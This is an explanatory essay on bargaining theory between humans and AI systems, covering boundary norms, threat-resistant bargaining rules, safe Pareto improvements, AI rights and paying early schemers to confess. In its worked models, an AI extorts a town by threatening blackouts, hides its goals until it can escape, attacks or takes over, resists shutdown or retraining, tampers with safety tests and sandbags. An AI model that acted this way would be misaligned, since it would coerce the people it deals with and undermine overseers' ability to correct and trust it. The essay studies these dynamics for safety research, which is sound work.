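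The total is 120 in both cases. A commenter connected the post with Coase's theorem, which says that when rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach an efficient arrangement whoever holds the rights. Another commenter acknowledged that the two were at least distantly related. A badly placed boundary can thus be useful because it gives the parties something definite to trade from, even though it divides the gains unfairly. The same comment raised a complication called the endowment effect. People tend to value things more because they own them, which can prevent a trade that would otherwise happen.

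Boundaries are least able to settle the no-deal outcome when the dispute is about the boundaries themselves. Critch writes that war consists almost entirely of violating existing boundaries, or threatening to, and deciding what the new ones will be. The two sides then disagree about what each would keep if both walked away, so the no-deal outcome is again the expected result of fighting, as in Fearon's theory.

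### What happens after a boundary fails

Vladimir Nesov, commenting under Critch's post, suggested that bargaining might continue after a boundary fails. If an encounter would break the parties' boundaries, it moves a step from trade towards conflict, and they can negotiate again from "tighter less comfortable boundaries". If that also fails, the process repeats, and Nesov thought it might continue until the parties could no longer judge how good or bad the outcomes were.

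The town's outermost boundary might enclose its land and power lines, and a tighter one only its buildings and people. Suppose that if talks fail at the outer boundary, the AI system cuts the lines and the two negotiate again from (0, 15). They would then agree on (52.5, 67.5). If both sides foresee this, the no-deal outcome of the first negotiation is (52.5, 67.5), not (30, 20). That pair is already on the frontier, so the first negotiation has nothing left to divide and ends there too, just as it would without the outer boundary.

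The outer boundary makes a difference only if crossing it causes losses. Suppose that in moving to the second negotiation, the AI system loses 15 points and the town loses 5, perhaps because the town's allies respond. Failure in the first negotiation then leads to (47.5, 52.5), and the agreement is (57.5, 62.5). The town gains 5 points, half the difference between the two losses. If the losses were equal, the town would again gain nothing from the outer boundary. Nesov's comment doesn't give this formula, but the result fits Friedman's account of people who hold their property by making intruders lose more than they gain.

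### Defining a boundary mathematically

In complaining that biology already had the idea, Kulveit also pointed to work on autopoiesis, the way living systems produce and maintain themselves. Friston's research describes living things with Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that once the state of the blanket is known, the outside gives no further information about the inside. In October 2022, Critch used a directed version of this to define boundaries. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* explains that the definition divides the world into the system's interior, or "viscera", an active boundary through which the system affects its surroundings, a passive boundary through which they affect it, and the environment. Infiltration is the information that gets from the environment into the viscera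 and the active boundary without passing through the proper channel, and exfiltration is the information that leaks out from the viscera in the same way. The boundary is a good description of the system over some period if both stay small and the system's own choices help to keep them small. One could therefore measure in principle whether a boundary is intact, although the post says the definition is so general that it is unclear how to apply it in the real world. For bargaining, this is the wrong quantity to measure, because an AI system that switches off the town's electricity sends hardly more than one bit of information across the boundary, yet the town loses 30 points. The definition also doesn't determine who ought to own the river.

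### From a bargaining rule to a shared norm

In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch moved from negotiations between two parties to norms that very different civilizations might share without ever meeting. He argues that civilizations can work out what others like them would endorse without having to simulate each other, much as moral philosophers reason about what everyone should do. He thinks respect for boundaries is probably one of these norms, because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function and because the idea is easy to agree on. Under this norm, for example, an alien civilization should get our consent before visiting Earth.

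If this is right, the parties would have a convention even without a shared history, as when a town deals with a new kind of AI system. But Critch puts off arguing hard for one supporting claim, that norms seem deeper to people when they concern boundaries. Critch also strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically, and warns readers not to expect a solution to AI safety.

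A review posted under *Acausal normalcy* was sceptical that boundaries play a central role, calling the idea "somewhat plausible but far from clear" and noting that Critch had so far produced little compelling mathematics to support it. The reviewer also doubted that the norms would protect humans. The usual reason to be nice to others is that they will then be nice to you, and this reason is weaker for a party that has less to fear from others. It's also unclear who counts as one of the "others". Humans might not be advanced enough to qualify, or their treatment of animals might already have marked them as a species that doesn't cooperate.

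Critch made a more careful claim on the subject in February 2026. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch asks what an extremely diverse population of intelligent beings would answer if each had to call a behaviour good or bad and all were trying to give the same answer. A behaviour is "Schelling-good" if most would answer "good". The label is a reason for or against an act, but it allows exceptions.

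Critch's main example is stealing, defined as violating the resource boundaries of a party that is capable of coordination, without permission and in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. Critch argues that anything with an internal structure needs some of that structure to stay stable, from the chemical pathways in a cell to the memory that programs share in a computer. A civilization that endorsed stealing would have to devote a lot of resources to guarding everything from everyone. Critch reasons that other intelligent beings would notice that the case against stealing is much easier to make than the case for it, expect others to notice this too, and converge on the view that stealing is bad.

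Applying this to bargaining, Critch judges it Schelling-good to keep resource boundaries stable and clear to both sides, and to prefer bargaining and consent to unilateral seizure, but doesn't argue for that case in detail. Critch considers it Schelling-bad to threaten another civilization in order to take its resources. The boundary-based default needs these judgements, but Critch distinguishes recognizing a norm from endorsing it and from following it. In communities Critch has known, almost anyone would have guessed that the expected answer about premarital sex was "bad", yet most people were having it. Critch adds that Schelling morality won't necessarily control AI systems either.

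A no-deal outcome depends on whether the parties will follow the norm. Suppose the town and the AI system both think the AI system will leave the power on with probability q if talks fail. The expected no-deal outcome is (30q, 15 + 5q), and Nash's solution gives the town 52.5 + 12.5q. The town gets 5 more points if evidence about what AI systems do raises q from one half to nine tenths, but it gets no more if the AI system recognizes the norm without becoming more likely to follow it.

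Critch deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism from the definition of stealing because everyone involved already expects them. As a result, if the AI system had blacked out the town after every failed negotiation for ten years, the eleventh year's blackout might not count as a violation, even though the first year's did.

In the comments under *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong writer, raised a related problem about AI agents. Dai routinely shuts down coding agents that go wrong and reclaims their resources, and the agents do the same to their sub-agents. Dai suggested that a civilization of countless agents under one central superintelligence might conquer its planet and never think of stealing as a moral issue. Critch asked how often Dai intervenes and said that if it is at nearly every step, it makes more sense to draw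 the boundary around the whole system than around the coding agent. That reply works for a program under constant supervision, but it also shows that control can move a boundary. By the same reasoning, a human institution that an AI system had come to direct at every step might count as part of the AI system.

Critch has explained that the interest in boundaries came from working on a mathematical description of agents that are part of the world they act in. Critch noticed that wherever such agents last, there are tendencies to respect their boundaries, "almost tautologically". This is a reason to expect respect for boundaries among things that have survived, but it doesn't show that any particular boundary will survive a new and stronger neighbour, because we no longer see the ones that failed.

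Another commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* thought that norms of coordination clearly make sense between parties within a few orders of magnitude of each other in power, but wanted a better reason to apply them to grass. Critch answered that they apply less strongly to grass than to humans, but still apply to some degree. When someone else proposed that exploiting powerless beings would be Schelling-good, Critch disagreed, speculating that sentient beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. This is the veil of ignorance again, but with a risk that real parties face instead of an imaginary lottery. Critch was less confident of it than of the norm against stealing, and not at all confident about how widely anyone follows it. The insurance also appeals least to a party that never expects to need it, such as an AI system sure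 of staying stronger than the town.

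## After 2022: other ways to fix the no-deal outcome

Critch's answer relies on a wall, a convention or somebody's consent to stop the AI system from cutting the power. Researchers have tried two other approaches that do without these. A LessWrong author who writes as Diffractor looked for bargaining rules that ignore any harm a party would not want to carry out once talks had failed. Game theorists, several of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization in London, tried to make failed talks less destructive without ruling out threats.

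### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

Diffractor's *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* begins by criticizing the coco value, which starts from each side's best threat and splits the surplus equally. Suppose one side learns to do something that costs it nothing and that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. The coco value then gives the first side $500 for not doing it. The post's example of such an act is the torture curse from the Harry Potter books. Diffractor accepts the coco value's result for the hot-dog vendors but objects that the formula rewards people for inventing nastier things to do to each other.

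Diffractor traced the trouble to the Kalais' axiom that an extra option can never reduce what a player gets. The game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve, suggests that it can. A driver whose car has no steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. If somebody fits a wheel, the opponent will start demanding that this driver swerve some of the time. In the same way, it can make sense to pay a person who is physically unable to do anything except hurt you, but that is no reason to pay someone who could stop.

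Diffractor's first proposal accepts a no-deal outcome only if each side's conduct is the best response to the other's. The two sides then split the surplus equally. They may also use a shared random signal, such as a coin toss, to decide who does what, as long as neither would gain by ignoring it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium.

In the plant example, neither side would gain by carrying out its threat once the talks had failed, so the no-deal outcome is (30, 20) and the agreement is (65, 55). The rule gives the same results as the boundary-based default, although it is not defined in terms of boundaries.

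The post acknowledges two big problems. First, there is often more than one acceptable fallback and no principled way to choose among them. In Myerson's example of an asset worth 99, the whole 99 goes to whichever person claims it while the other defers, so there is no surplus to split and the choice of fallback decides who gets the asset. Boundaries are supposed to provide a shared idea of who owns the asset, which would settle the matter. Second, when there are more than two parties, what a group could get on its own depends on whether everybody else unites against it or acts separately, and the post has no good way to decide which to assume.

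One commenter also argued that a party free to choose its policy in advance could sincerely choose to drive straight ahead if bargaining broke down, because having that policy gets it a better deal. Some decision theories recommend choosing policies this way, and a party that follows one of them would sincerely intend to carry out the threat. The same commenter noted, as a weaker argument, that the proposal rewards parties for changing their preferences before the talks. If an AI system came to enjoy blackouts enough to gain 1 point from causing one, instead of losing 5, the no-deal outcome would become (0, 21) and the agreement (49.5, 70.5).

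The commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. That is hard to find out if the parties always agree, so it would mean studying negotiations that fail. Another reader pointed to Critch's post on boundaries.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor's next proposal was the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is easiest to follow when only one side can act and the other can only pay. Suppose that Bob can do three things to Alice, with payoffs listed as (Alice, Bob):

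- leave her alone: (30, 20)
- help her: (100, 10)
- harm her: (0, 15)

Suppose also that the two can transfer points to each other. Their best total is 110, which they reach if Bob helps. On his own, Bob would leave Alice alone and get 20. The ROSE value gives him those 20 points and gives Alice the other 90. In practice, she gives him 10 points to make up for what he loses by helping, plus a tiny amount more so that he prefers to help. Bob gains nothing from his ability to harm her, because he would be worse off if he used it.

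Diffractor proved that in this one-sided case, no other division satisfies five conditions:

1. Each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself.
2. Giving Bob an option that duplicates what he can already do changes nothing.
3. The two reach the largest possible total.
4. Bob never loses by gaining options, or gains by losing them.
5. Costless ways of destroying either side's payoff change nothing.

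The last condition is the one that blocks threats. The proof builds up Bob's options in stages:

1. Suppose that Bob can only help, or press a button that leads directly to (90, 20). Alice is sure of 90 and Bob can guarantee himself 20. These add up to the best total, so the division must be (90, 20).
2. Let Bob also destroy any amount of either side's payoff at no cost. By the fifth condition, the division stays the same.
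3. Add Bob's two missing options. He could already produce (30, 20) by pressing the button and destroying 60 of Alice's points, and (0, 15) by destroying 90 of hers and 5 of his own. By the second condition, nothing changes.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy, which leaves the original game. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than 20, but he can still guarantee 20 by leaving Alice alone. Alice gets the rest of the total, which is 90.

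Suppose Bob could also seize Alice's goods, which would lead to (0, 60). The best total is still 110, and the table shows how this option affects the result under each of four rules.

| Rule | Bob cannot seize | Bob can seize |
|---|---|---|
| Coco value | (47.5, 62.5) | (25, 85) |
| Equal split from a best-response fallback | (60, 50) | (25, 85) |
| ROSE value | (90, 20) | (50, 60) |
| Equal split from the boundary-based default | (60, 50) | (60, 50) |

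The ROSE value removes threats that Bob would not want to carry out, but he would want to seize Alice's goods. Being able to seize them gains him 40 points under the ROSE value, compared with 22.5 under the coco value, although Alice still ends up with twice as much as the coco value gives her. The best-response fallback loses its entire advantage over the coco value. Only the boundary-based default is unaffected, but it gives Bob 50, and he could get 60 by taking Alice's goods and refusing to talk. Its (60, 50) division will last only if something other than the bargain stops him.

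When Alice can't yet seize anything, the ROSE value may give Bob too little. A commenter imagined himself in Bob's place, as a baker who had already made some bread and could either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays one cent. If Bob phones her before baking and the ingredients cost $1, she pays $1.01, which leaves him one cent of profit. His refusal to hand over the bread counts as a threat he has no reason to carry out. Under the boundary-based default, the bread is his, and he can use its value to Alice to negotiate a price.

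The result is more balanced when both sides have to agree to a sale. If a widget is worth $5 to the seller and $13 to the buyer, the ROSE value sets the price at $9, as the older theories do.

### Two-sided bargains and conditional threats

When both sides can act, Diffractor averages the outcomes of two imaginary negotiations. In each, one side moves first and claims the most it can get while leaving the other just enough to cooperate.

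For bargains without money, Diffractor uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate between the two sides' points. In the plant example, this puts the agreement at (70, 50), the same as the equal-sacrifice solution, but without comparing the two utility scales directly. The threat to cut the power doesn't change the agreement. More generally, Diffractor argues that if you have settled on an acceptable deal and then learn that sharks will eat you if you disagree, you shouldn't change the deal. The no-deal outcome matters only when it limits how much a side could ask for before the other walked out. Theft still benefits the thief because it lowers the most that the town could ask for. With a curved frontier, several points may qualify, and Diffractor tentatively suggests bargaining again over which of them to choose.

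Diffractor pointed out a gap in the protection against threats. Suppose Alice acquires a device that can take 8 points from Bob without losing any herself. If the device hurts him whatever he does, the division stays at (90, 20). If it hurts him only when he doesn't help, the division changes. When Alice moves first, Bob's best alternative to helping is now worth 12 instead of 20, so she gets 98 and he gets 12. When Bob moves first, he still gets 20. The average is (94, 16), so Alice gains 4 points from the conditional threat.

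A side gains less from such threats than it would under the coco value. In Diffractor's illustration, one side gets a new option that would make it $10 better off and the other side $100 worse off. The other side would pay $10 to avoid this and keep everything else, whereas the coco value could give the first side $55. Diffractor later reported finding a rule that provably blocks conditional threats, after an earlier candidate turned out to have the same weakness, but said a lot of work remained.

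Diffractor did repair another fault, in the first version for more than two players, which gave each player a share based on what it added to every possible group. Diffractor tested that version on a shared house containing a bomb, which counted as a player and lost 1 point if it didn't explode. An explosion would give everyone 0, and a dollar from any housemate would prevent it. Because almost every group was worse off for having to look after the bomb, the bomb's share came out close to −1, so it would explode. The final version puts the players in a random order and lets each claim what it adds to those before it, in a way that guarantees everyone at least what they could secure alone.

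### Making failed talks less harmful

Another approach is to leave the threats and demands as they are and change only what happens when they conflict. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change that leaves no side worse off, however the sides would have bargained without it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give the example of two countries that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and send troops.

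If both countries demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if neither does, each gets 1. The parliaments don't know how their commissions will play, but they can still agree to instruct them not to raise an army and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, the result is a diplomatic clash that is really worth 1 to each country.

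If the commissions would have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, and the countries would have gone to war one time in sixteen. In that case, the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The benefit doesn't depend on the commissions playing that equilibrium, because every possible outcome under the agreement is at least as good as the one it replaces. The argument does assume that the commissions ignore options that are always worse, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way.

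An earlier version of the idea was the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. For example, the town could make its AI negotiator care so much about a worthless statue that it would concede as much to save the statue as to keep the lights on. If the AI system would lose fewer points by smashing the statue than the 5 it would lose by cutting the power, it would threaten the statue instead.

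DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a related arrangement in which the parties bargain as before but accept the result of a simulated war if talks fail. In Fearon's $100 example, a coin toss for the money would be worth $50 to each person, instead of the $30 each expects from a fight.

These methods require trust in how a delegate makes its decisions, which is hard to establish when the delegate is a person or a government. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead uses promises that outsiders can check afterwards. Its example is a dispute between two countries over a seaway that melting ice has opened. If both countries only announce a claim, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. Both countries may expect to get 5, in which case they can't agree on any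 single outcome because none is worth more than 7 in total.

The two countries can still agree to write their choices on pieces of paper, reveal them together, and carry out the lottery they fixed in advance for that combination. The lotteries are worth 3.2 each if both write "announce", 5 and 2 if only one writes "navy", and −4 each if both do. Each payoff is 0.6 times the original plus 2, so the countries' incentives are the same as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld print the last payoff as −5.5, which doesn't fit this formula. The guarantee covers only average payoffs, since a payoff of −4 still means a naval war half the time.

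### Whether each side would agree to it

A party might reject an arrangement that would make everyone better off because it is holding out for a different improvement. For example, one country might want a lottery based on its chance of winning a war while the other wants a coin toss. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied this problem in computer programs that can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, both get nothing. Each may insist on its favourite slot because it expects the other to give in.

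A renegotiating program makes its usual demand, but if the demands clash, it looks for a better outcome that both programs propose. Here both could fall back on the third slot. Neither has a reason to become more stubborn, because the fallback gives it no more than giving in would have. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, each side would always be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where it gets its lowest payoff among the efficient deals.

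In the plant example, the worst efficient deal for the town gives the town 40, and the worst for the AI system gives the AI system 20, so they would get at least (40, 20) if talks failed. The AI system's threats don't change that pair. Diffractor's solution starts from the same point, as Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. Splitting the remaining 60 points equally gives (70, 50), the ROSE value.

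The table shows what the town and the AI system would get on average if one negotiation in five failed. In the first three rows, the agreements are at (52.5, 67.5), because the threat to cut the power still affects the bargaining.

| If talks fail | Town's average | AI system's average |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system cuts the power | 42 | 57 |
| The AI system leaves the power on, but both bargain as if it would cut it | 48 | 58 |
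| The two renegotiate to (40, 20) | 50 | 58 |
| Boundary-based default, with agreements at (65, 55) | 58 | 48 |

A safe Pareto improvement prevents the damage but not the extortion. It is easier to get the AI system to accept this than the boundary-based default, because the system gains a point from the safe Pareto improvement and would lose 9 points under the default. The town recovers only 6 to 8 of the 16 points it loses to the threat.

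Even those gains could disappear if making failure less harmful led the AI system to bargain harder. If it pushed the town's share of each agreement down by 7.5 points, the town would average 42 with the mock blackout, as it did with the real one. DiGiovanni suggests in a research agenda that a party should take part only if doing so doesn't change the other side's demands. Some researchers want a stricter condition, under which the other side makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the party would refuse. It is unclear which condition is necessary, or how anyone could verify what an AI system would have done otherwise. The proofs by DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other perfectly and that all sides commit at the same time.

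Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested how often such improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 options. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common and much larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because each player could use them to push for a version that favoured itself.

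Another fix brings in an outside investor. In one version of chicken, each driver loses 9 points in a crash, while every other outcome is worth 6 points to the two drivers combined. The drivers agree to settle the game on paper instead of driving. If both write "dare", they pay the 24 points saved by not crashing to an investor who bought the right to them beforehand, so each driver still ends up at −9. If each driver would write "dare" one time in six, that right is worth two-thirds of a point, and the drivers can share this payment whatever they write.

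DiGiovanni's later *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that the parties reach any kind of equilibrium. Each of two AI agents can first bind itself to a way of bargaining, or avoid learning what the other has bound itself to, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. Each then announces its demands and what it will do if the talks fail. The no-deal outcome therefore depends on two separate choices, which may be incompatible. Two agents that each lock in a demand for 60% before seeing the other's will end up in whatever conflict they have announced. A safe Pareto improvement could make the conflict less harmful, but not necessarily by much. In one of the agenda's examples, the improvement is that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices, which is better for both of them but wouldn't respect anyone's boundaries.

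### What a generous default costs

All these proposals try to keep the no-deal outcome from being too bad, but it can also be so good that there is little left to negotiate. In the comments under John (2025), *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, a researcher described this problem in work on dividing a charitable budget between people with different moral views. The researcher's group first assumed that, with no deal, the people holding each view would control their own share of the money. There were already projects that suited each view well, so everyone preferred the no-deal outcome to any compromise.

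Suppose two donors have $100 each and could pool their money for a project that neither likes best. Together they can spend twice as much as either could alone, so each will agree only if they think the project does at least half as much good per dollar as their favourite. Few projects meet this condition when the donors want very different things. But if they would otherwise give to opposite sides of a campaign and cancel each other out, almost any project that both find worthwhile is an improvement.

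The researcher's group could find compromises by starting from a neutral zero, but many parties would then have preferred their own share of the money. Starting from the worst possible outcome has a different problem. Suppose one view cares about suffering everywhere and the other only about its own surroundings. Compared with the present course of events, option A is worth 2 to the first view and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. The Nash product is 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins. Measured from the worst possible outcome, A is worth 10,002 and 12, and B is worth 10,004 and 8. The products are now about 120,000 and 80,000, so A wins. The view that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome loses influence, because the two extra points it gets from B are a tiny fraction of its gain over that outcome.

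A harsh default makes the surplus look larger without giving the parties anything more to share. In the plant example, the surplus is 70 points if neither side interferes and 119 if both carry out their threats, but the best total is 120 either way. If all the parties prefer the generous default to every possible compromise, then by their own standards they lose nothing by not making a deal. The lack of a deal hurts those who started with no share and could have gained only if the others had needed a deal.

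## From 2024: deals between humans and AI systems

So far, the plant example has assumed that the plant and its control network lie inside the AI system's boundary. Today they would lie inside somebody else's. Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever created it, and the owner may copy, modify or destroy it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, add that police and courts would take the owner's side if the system resisted. Such a system has no boundary of its own to fall back on when talks fail, so the boundary-based default sets a no-deal payoff for the town but not for the AI system.

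### What an AI system would take home

A person's boundary encloses their body, mind and memories together, so the person clearly keeps all three if there is no deal. An AI system's parts are easier to separate. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are stored as a file. A process is one copy of that file running on a computer, and thousands of copies can run at once. The system's memory is whatever record of earlier work its operator lets it keep.

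Suppose first that none of this lies inside the boundary. If the talks fail, the owner switches the system off, which the system scores at 0. The no-deal outcome is then (30, 0) and the surplus is 90 points, so Nash's solution gives (75, 45).

If the boundary covers only the weights, nobody may delete or retrain the system, but the owner may leave the file in storage. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that AI systems, unlike people, can go offline temporarily without permanent harm. But for a system with goals in the outside world, storage is better than deletion only if somebody eventually runs the file again. If the AI system puts the chance of getting its plant back at 40%, storage is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 points to it.

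A running process needs computers and electricity, which belong to somebody. A right to keep running is therefore partly a claim on what other people must provide, the kind of claim Friedman expected to cause conflict. The original no-deal outcome of (30, 20) makes sense only if the AI system owns or rents its machines as well as the plant.

| Inside the AI system's boundary | No-deal outcome | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
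|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (30, 0) | (75, 45) | (72, 48) |
| The weights | (30, 8) | (71, 49) | (70.4, 49.6) |
| The running process and the plant | (30, 20) | (65, 55) | (67.7, 52.3) |

The equal-sacrifice solution gives (70, 50) in every row, because none of these changes moves the ideal point.

The town gets the most when the AI system has nothing to fall back on, but this is risky. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) asks readers to imagine waking up as a highly intelligent being whose designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. Most people would respond with mistrust. Sekatskaya argues that such a threat works only if the system values its own continuation and the designers can keep a permanent advantage over it. Until it can escape, the system has a reason to hide its goals. If an escape would leave the town with nothing, a 13% chance of one roughly cancels the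 town's extra 10 points, since 0.87 × 75 is about 65.

Memory affects the terms of a deal more than it affects what each side gets without one. An owner who can erase a system's memory can break a promise without the system finding out. The owner can also test an offer on a thousand fresh copies to learn the least that any of them will accept. Salib and Goldstein would still deny AI systems a comprehensive right to privacy. They worry that a system could use privacy to develop dangerous abilities, and that two sides who can't judge each other's strength are more likely to fight.

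Under current law, then, nothing lies inside an AI system's boundary. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on how agents with different values should treat each other, argues that owning a backyard doesn't entitle anyone to abuse a digital mind in it, any more than it entitles them to abuse a child there. *Consider granting AIs freedom* goes further and suggests giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for, with self-ownership among the long-term aims. The post concedes that this would appear risky and would probably be very unpopular.

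### A game in which both sides expect an attack

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, posted the first version of their paper in 2024. Their argument for AI rights is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

The argument starts from the owner's incentives. An AI system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner will switch off or retrain the first one. The system can foresee this, and it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Since governments would help the owner, the system's potential opponents include everyone else.

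Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI systems can each attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting down, retraining or totally controlling the AI, while the AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their own goals.

| Payoffs (humans, AI) | AI ignores | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | (3,000, 3,000) | (0, 5,000) |
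| Humans attack | (5,000, 0) | (1,000, 1,000) |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side does nothing, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks. Both therefore attack, and each ends up with 1,000. The figures are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions could produce a milder game.

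In bargaining terms, (1,000, 1,000) is the no-deal outcome and (3,000, 3,000) is a deal that neither side can rely on. If one side broke a peace treaty by destroying the other, there would be no victim left to sue and perhaps no court to hear the case. Legal penalties wouldn't deter the AI, because it already expects the worst.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be switched off, which comes close to putting a boundary around the running process, would be a sufficient remedy on its own. In their model, humans who respect this right can still make the AI work for them. Humans then get 3,500 and the AI gets 1,500, which is better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But this result depends on the payoffs chosen. If a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI more than 1,000 and still keep the 3,000 they could get by leaving it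 alone. The right is also a pure transfer from humans to the AI, so the AI would have good reason to suspect that humans would withdraw it when it became a burden.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to hold property, and to sue anyone who wrongfully harms them (a tort claim). They model a single sale in which the buyer and the seller get 3 points each if both perform and 1 each if there is no trade. Without courts, a cheat gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so neither side trades. With courts, a breach leaves each with 2, so both perform. An ordinary court can enforce a sale like this, and the two sides can make many of them. After 1,667 sales, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

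This calculation gives future sales the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more sales were needed, but this is too optimistic. If each sale is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking is better. Trading is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per sale, which is about 20% a year with daily sales and 3% a year with weekly sales. The result depends on how often the two sides trade and on how large each trade is compared with the prize for winning a war.

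Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, since it is foolish to trade with somebody who is about to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should choose it only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one in a thousand. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Because the choice depends so much on expectations, Salib and Goldstein think that law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs. Legal rights for AI could be a focal point, like the river in Schelling's experiment, and granting them would signal that humans intend to trade.

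### Rights as a protected fallback

In this model, contracts create the gains, and property and tort rights protect the no-deal outcome. When the buyer and the seller can't agree on a price, the seller keeps the goods, the buyer keeps the money, and each has 1 point. This is the boundary-based default on a small scale, and it requires that refusing an offer be safe. Salib and Goldstein write that if humans were free to destroy AI systems, human offers "would resemble threats much more than bargains". They give the example of Portuguese inquisitors, who concentrated on the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could use the threat of the Inquisition to extort money from them.

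In the plant example, the town would prefer to grant only contract rights. The AI system could then trade but would still face being switched off if it refused, and the agreement would be (75, 45). Adding property and tort rights would move the agreement to (65, 55). But without those further rights, the system's owner could confiscate its 45 points, so the system would have little reason to cooperate. The town might therefore have to give up 10 points to get any deal.

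Some experts worry that rights for AI would outlaw the off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts routinely balance conflicting rights, and that existing law, including its guarantees of due process, poses no substantive obstacle to switching off an AI system that has rights. The boundary around a running process would then resemble a person's liberty, which a court can take away for a good reason but a trading partner can't take away because the person turned down an offer. Bargaining needs that distinction, but it might be hard to apply, because an owner who is losing a negotiation has an incentive to describe an uncooperative system as dangerous.

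The proposal also assumes that humans will have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think this could remain true even if AI systems were better than humans at every task. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because that half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. An AI system short of energy wouldn't do this, because people need energy too. In that case, Salib and Goldstein expect it to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

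Guive Assadi has proposed similar rights without relying on AI systems' need for human workers. These rights, discussed in AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), include a right to earn wages instead of being forced to work and a right to own stocks, land or bonds. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AI systems whose own wealth depends on property law would have a reason not to expropriate humans, because they might be next. This is similar to Friedman's explanation of why Britain defended the Falklands, and it works best if there is no natural place to stop once the exceptions begin. But the line between humans and AI systems is very clear, so AI systems might be able to agree to expropriate all humans and no AI systems.

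Salib and Goldstein don't expect rights to restrain a system that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. They worry more that a weaker system could use its earnings to become that strong. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as not buying weapons and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Because a violation might do no immediate harm, the penalties would depend on how much it helped the system gain power.

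### Paying an AI system to confess

Other proposals don't need any new law. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) suggests that developers might pay an AI system that is secretly working against them to admit it and cooperate. Such systems are called "schemers", and "early" ones are too weak to have a reasonable chance of taking over the world. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, safety researchers or independent funders could start on their own.

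Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes what each side might offer. Humans could offer money, or computing power that the system could use for tasks it prefers. The system could reveal that it had tampered with a safety test, report other copies of itself, or work to its full ability instead of hiding what it can do. An admission would be valuable even to a developer who already suspected misbehaviour, because researchers need concrete evidence of it to train safer successors.

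Without a deal, the developer goes on monitoring the system and eventually replaces it, unless it escapes first. If the system values a successful takeover at 100 points and replacement at 0, it should accept any credible offer worth more than 2 points when its chance of success is 2%, but it will want more than 90 points when its chance is 90%. This is why *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on weak systems and predicts that those able to take over would refuse.

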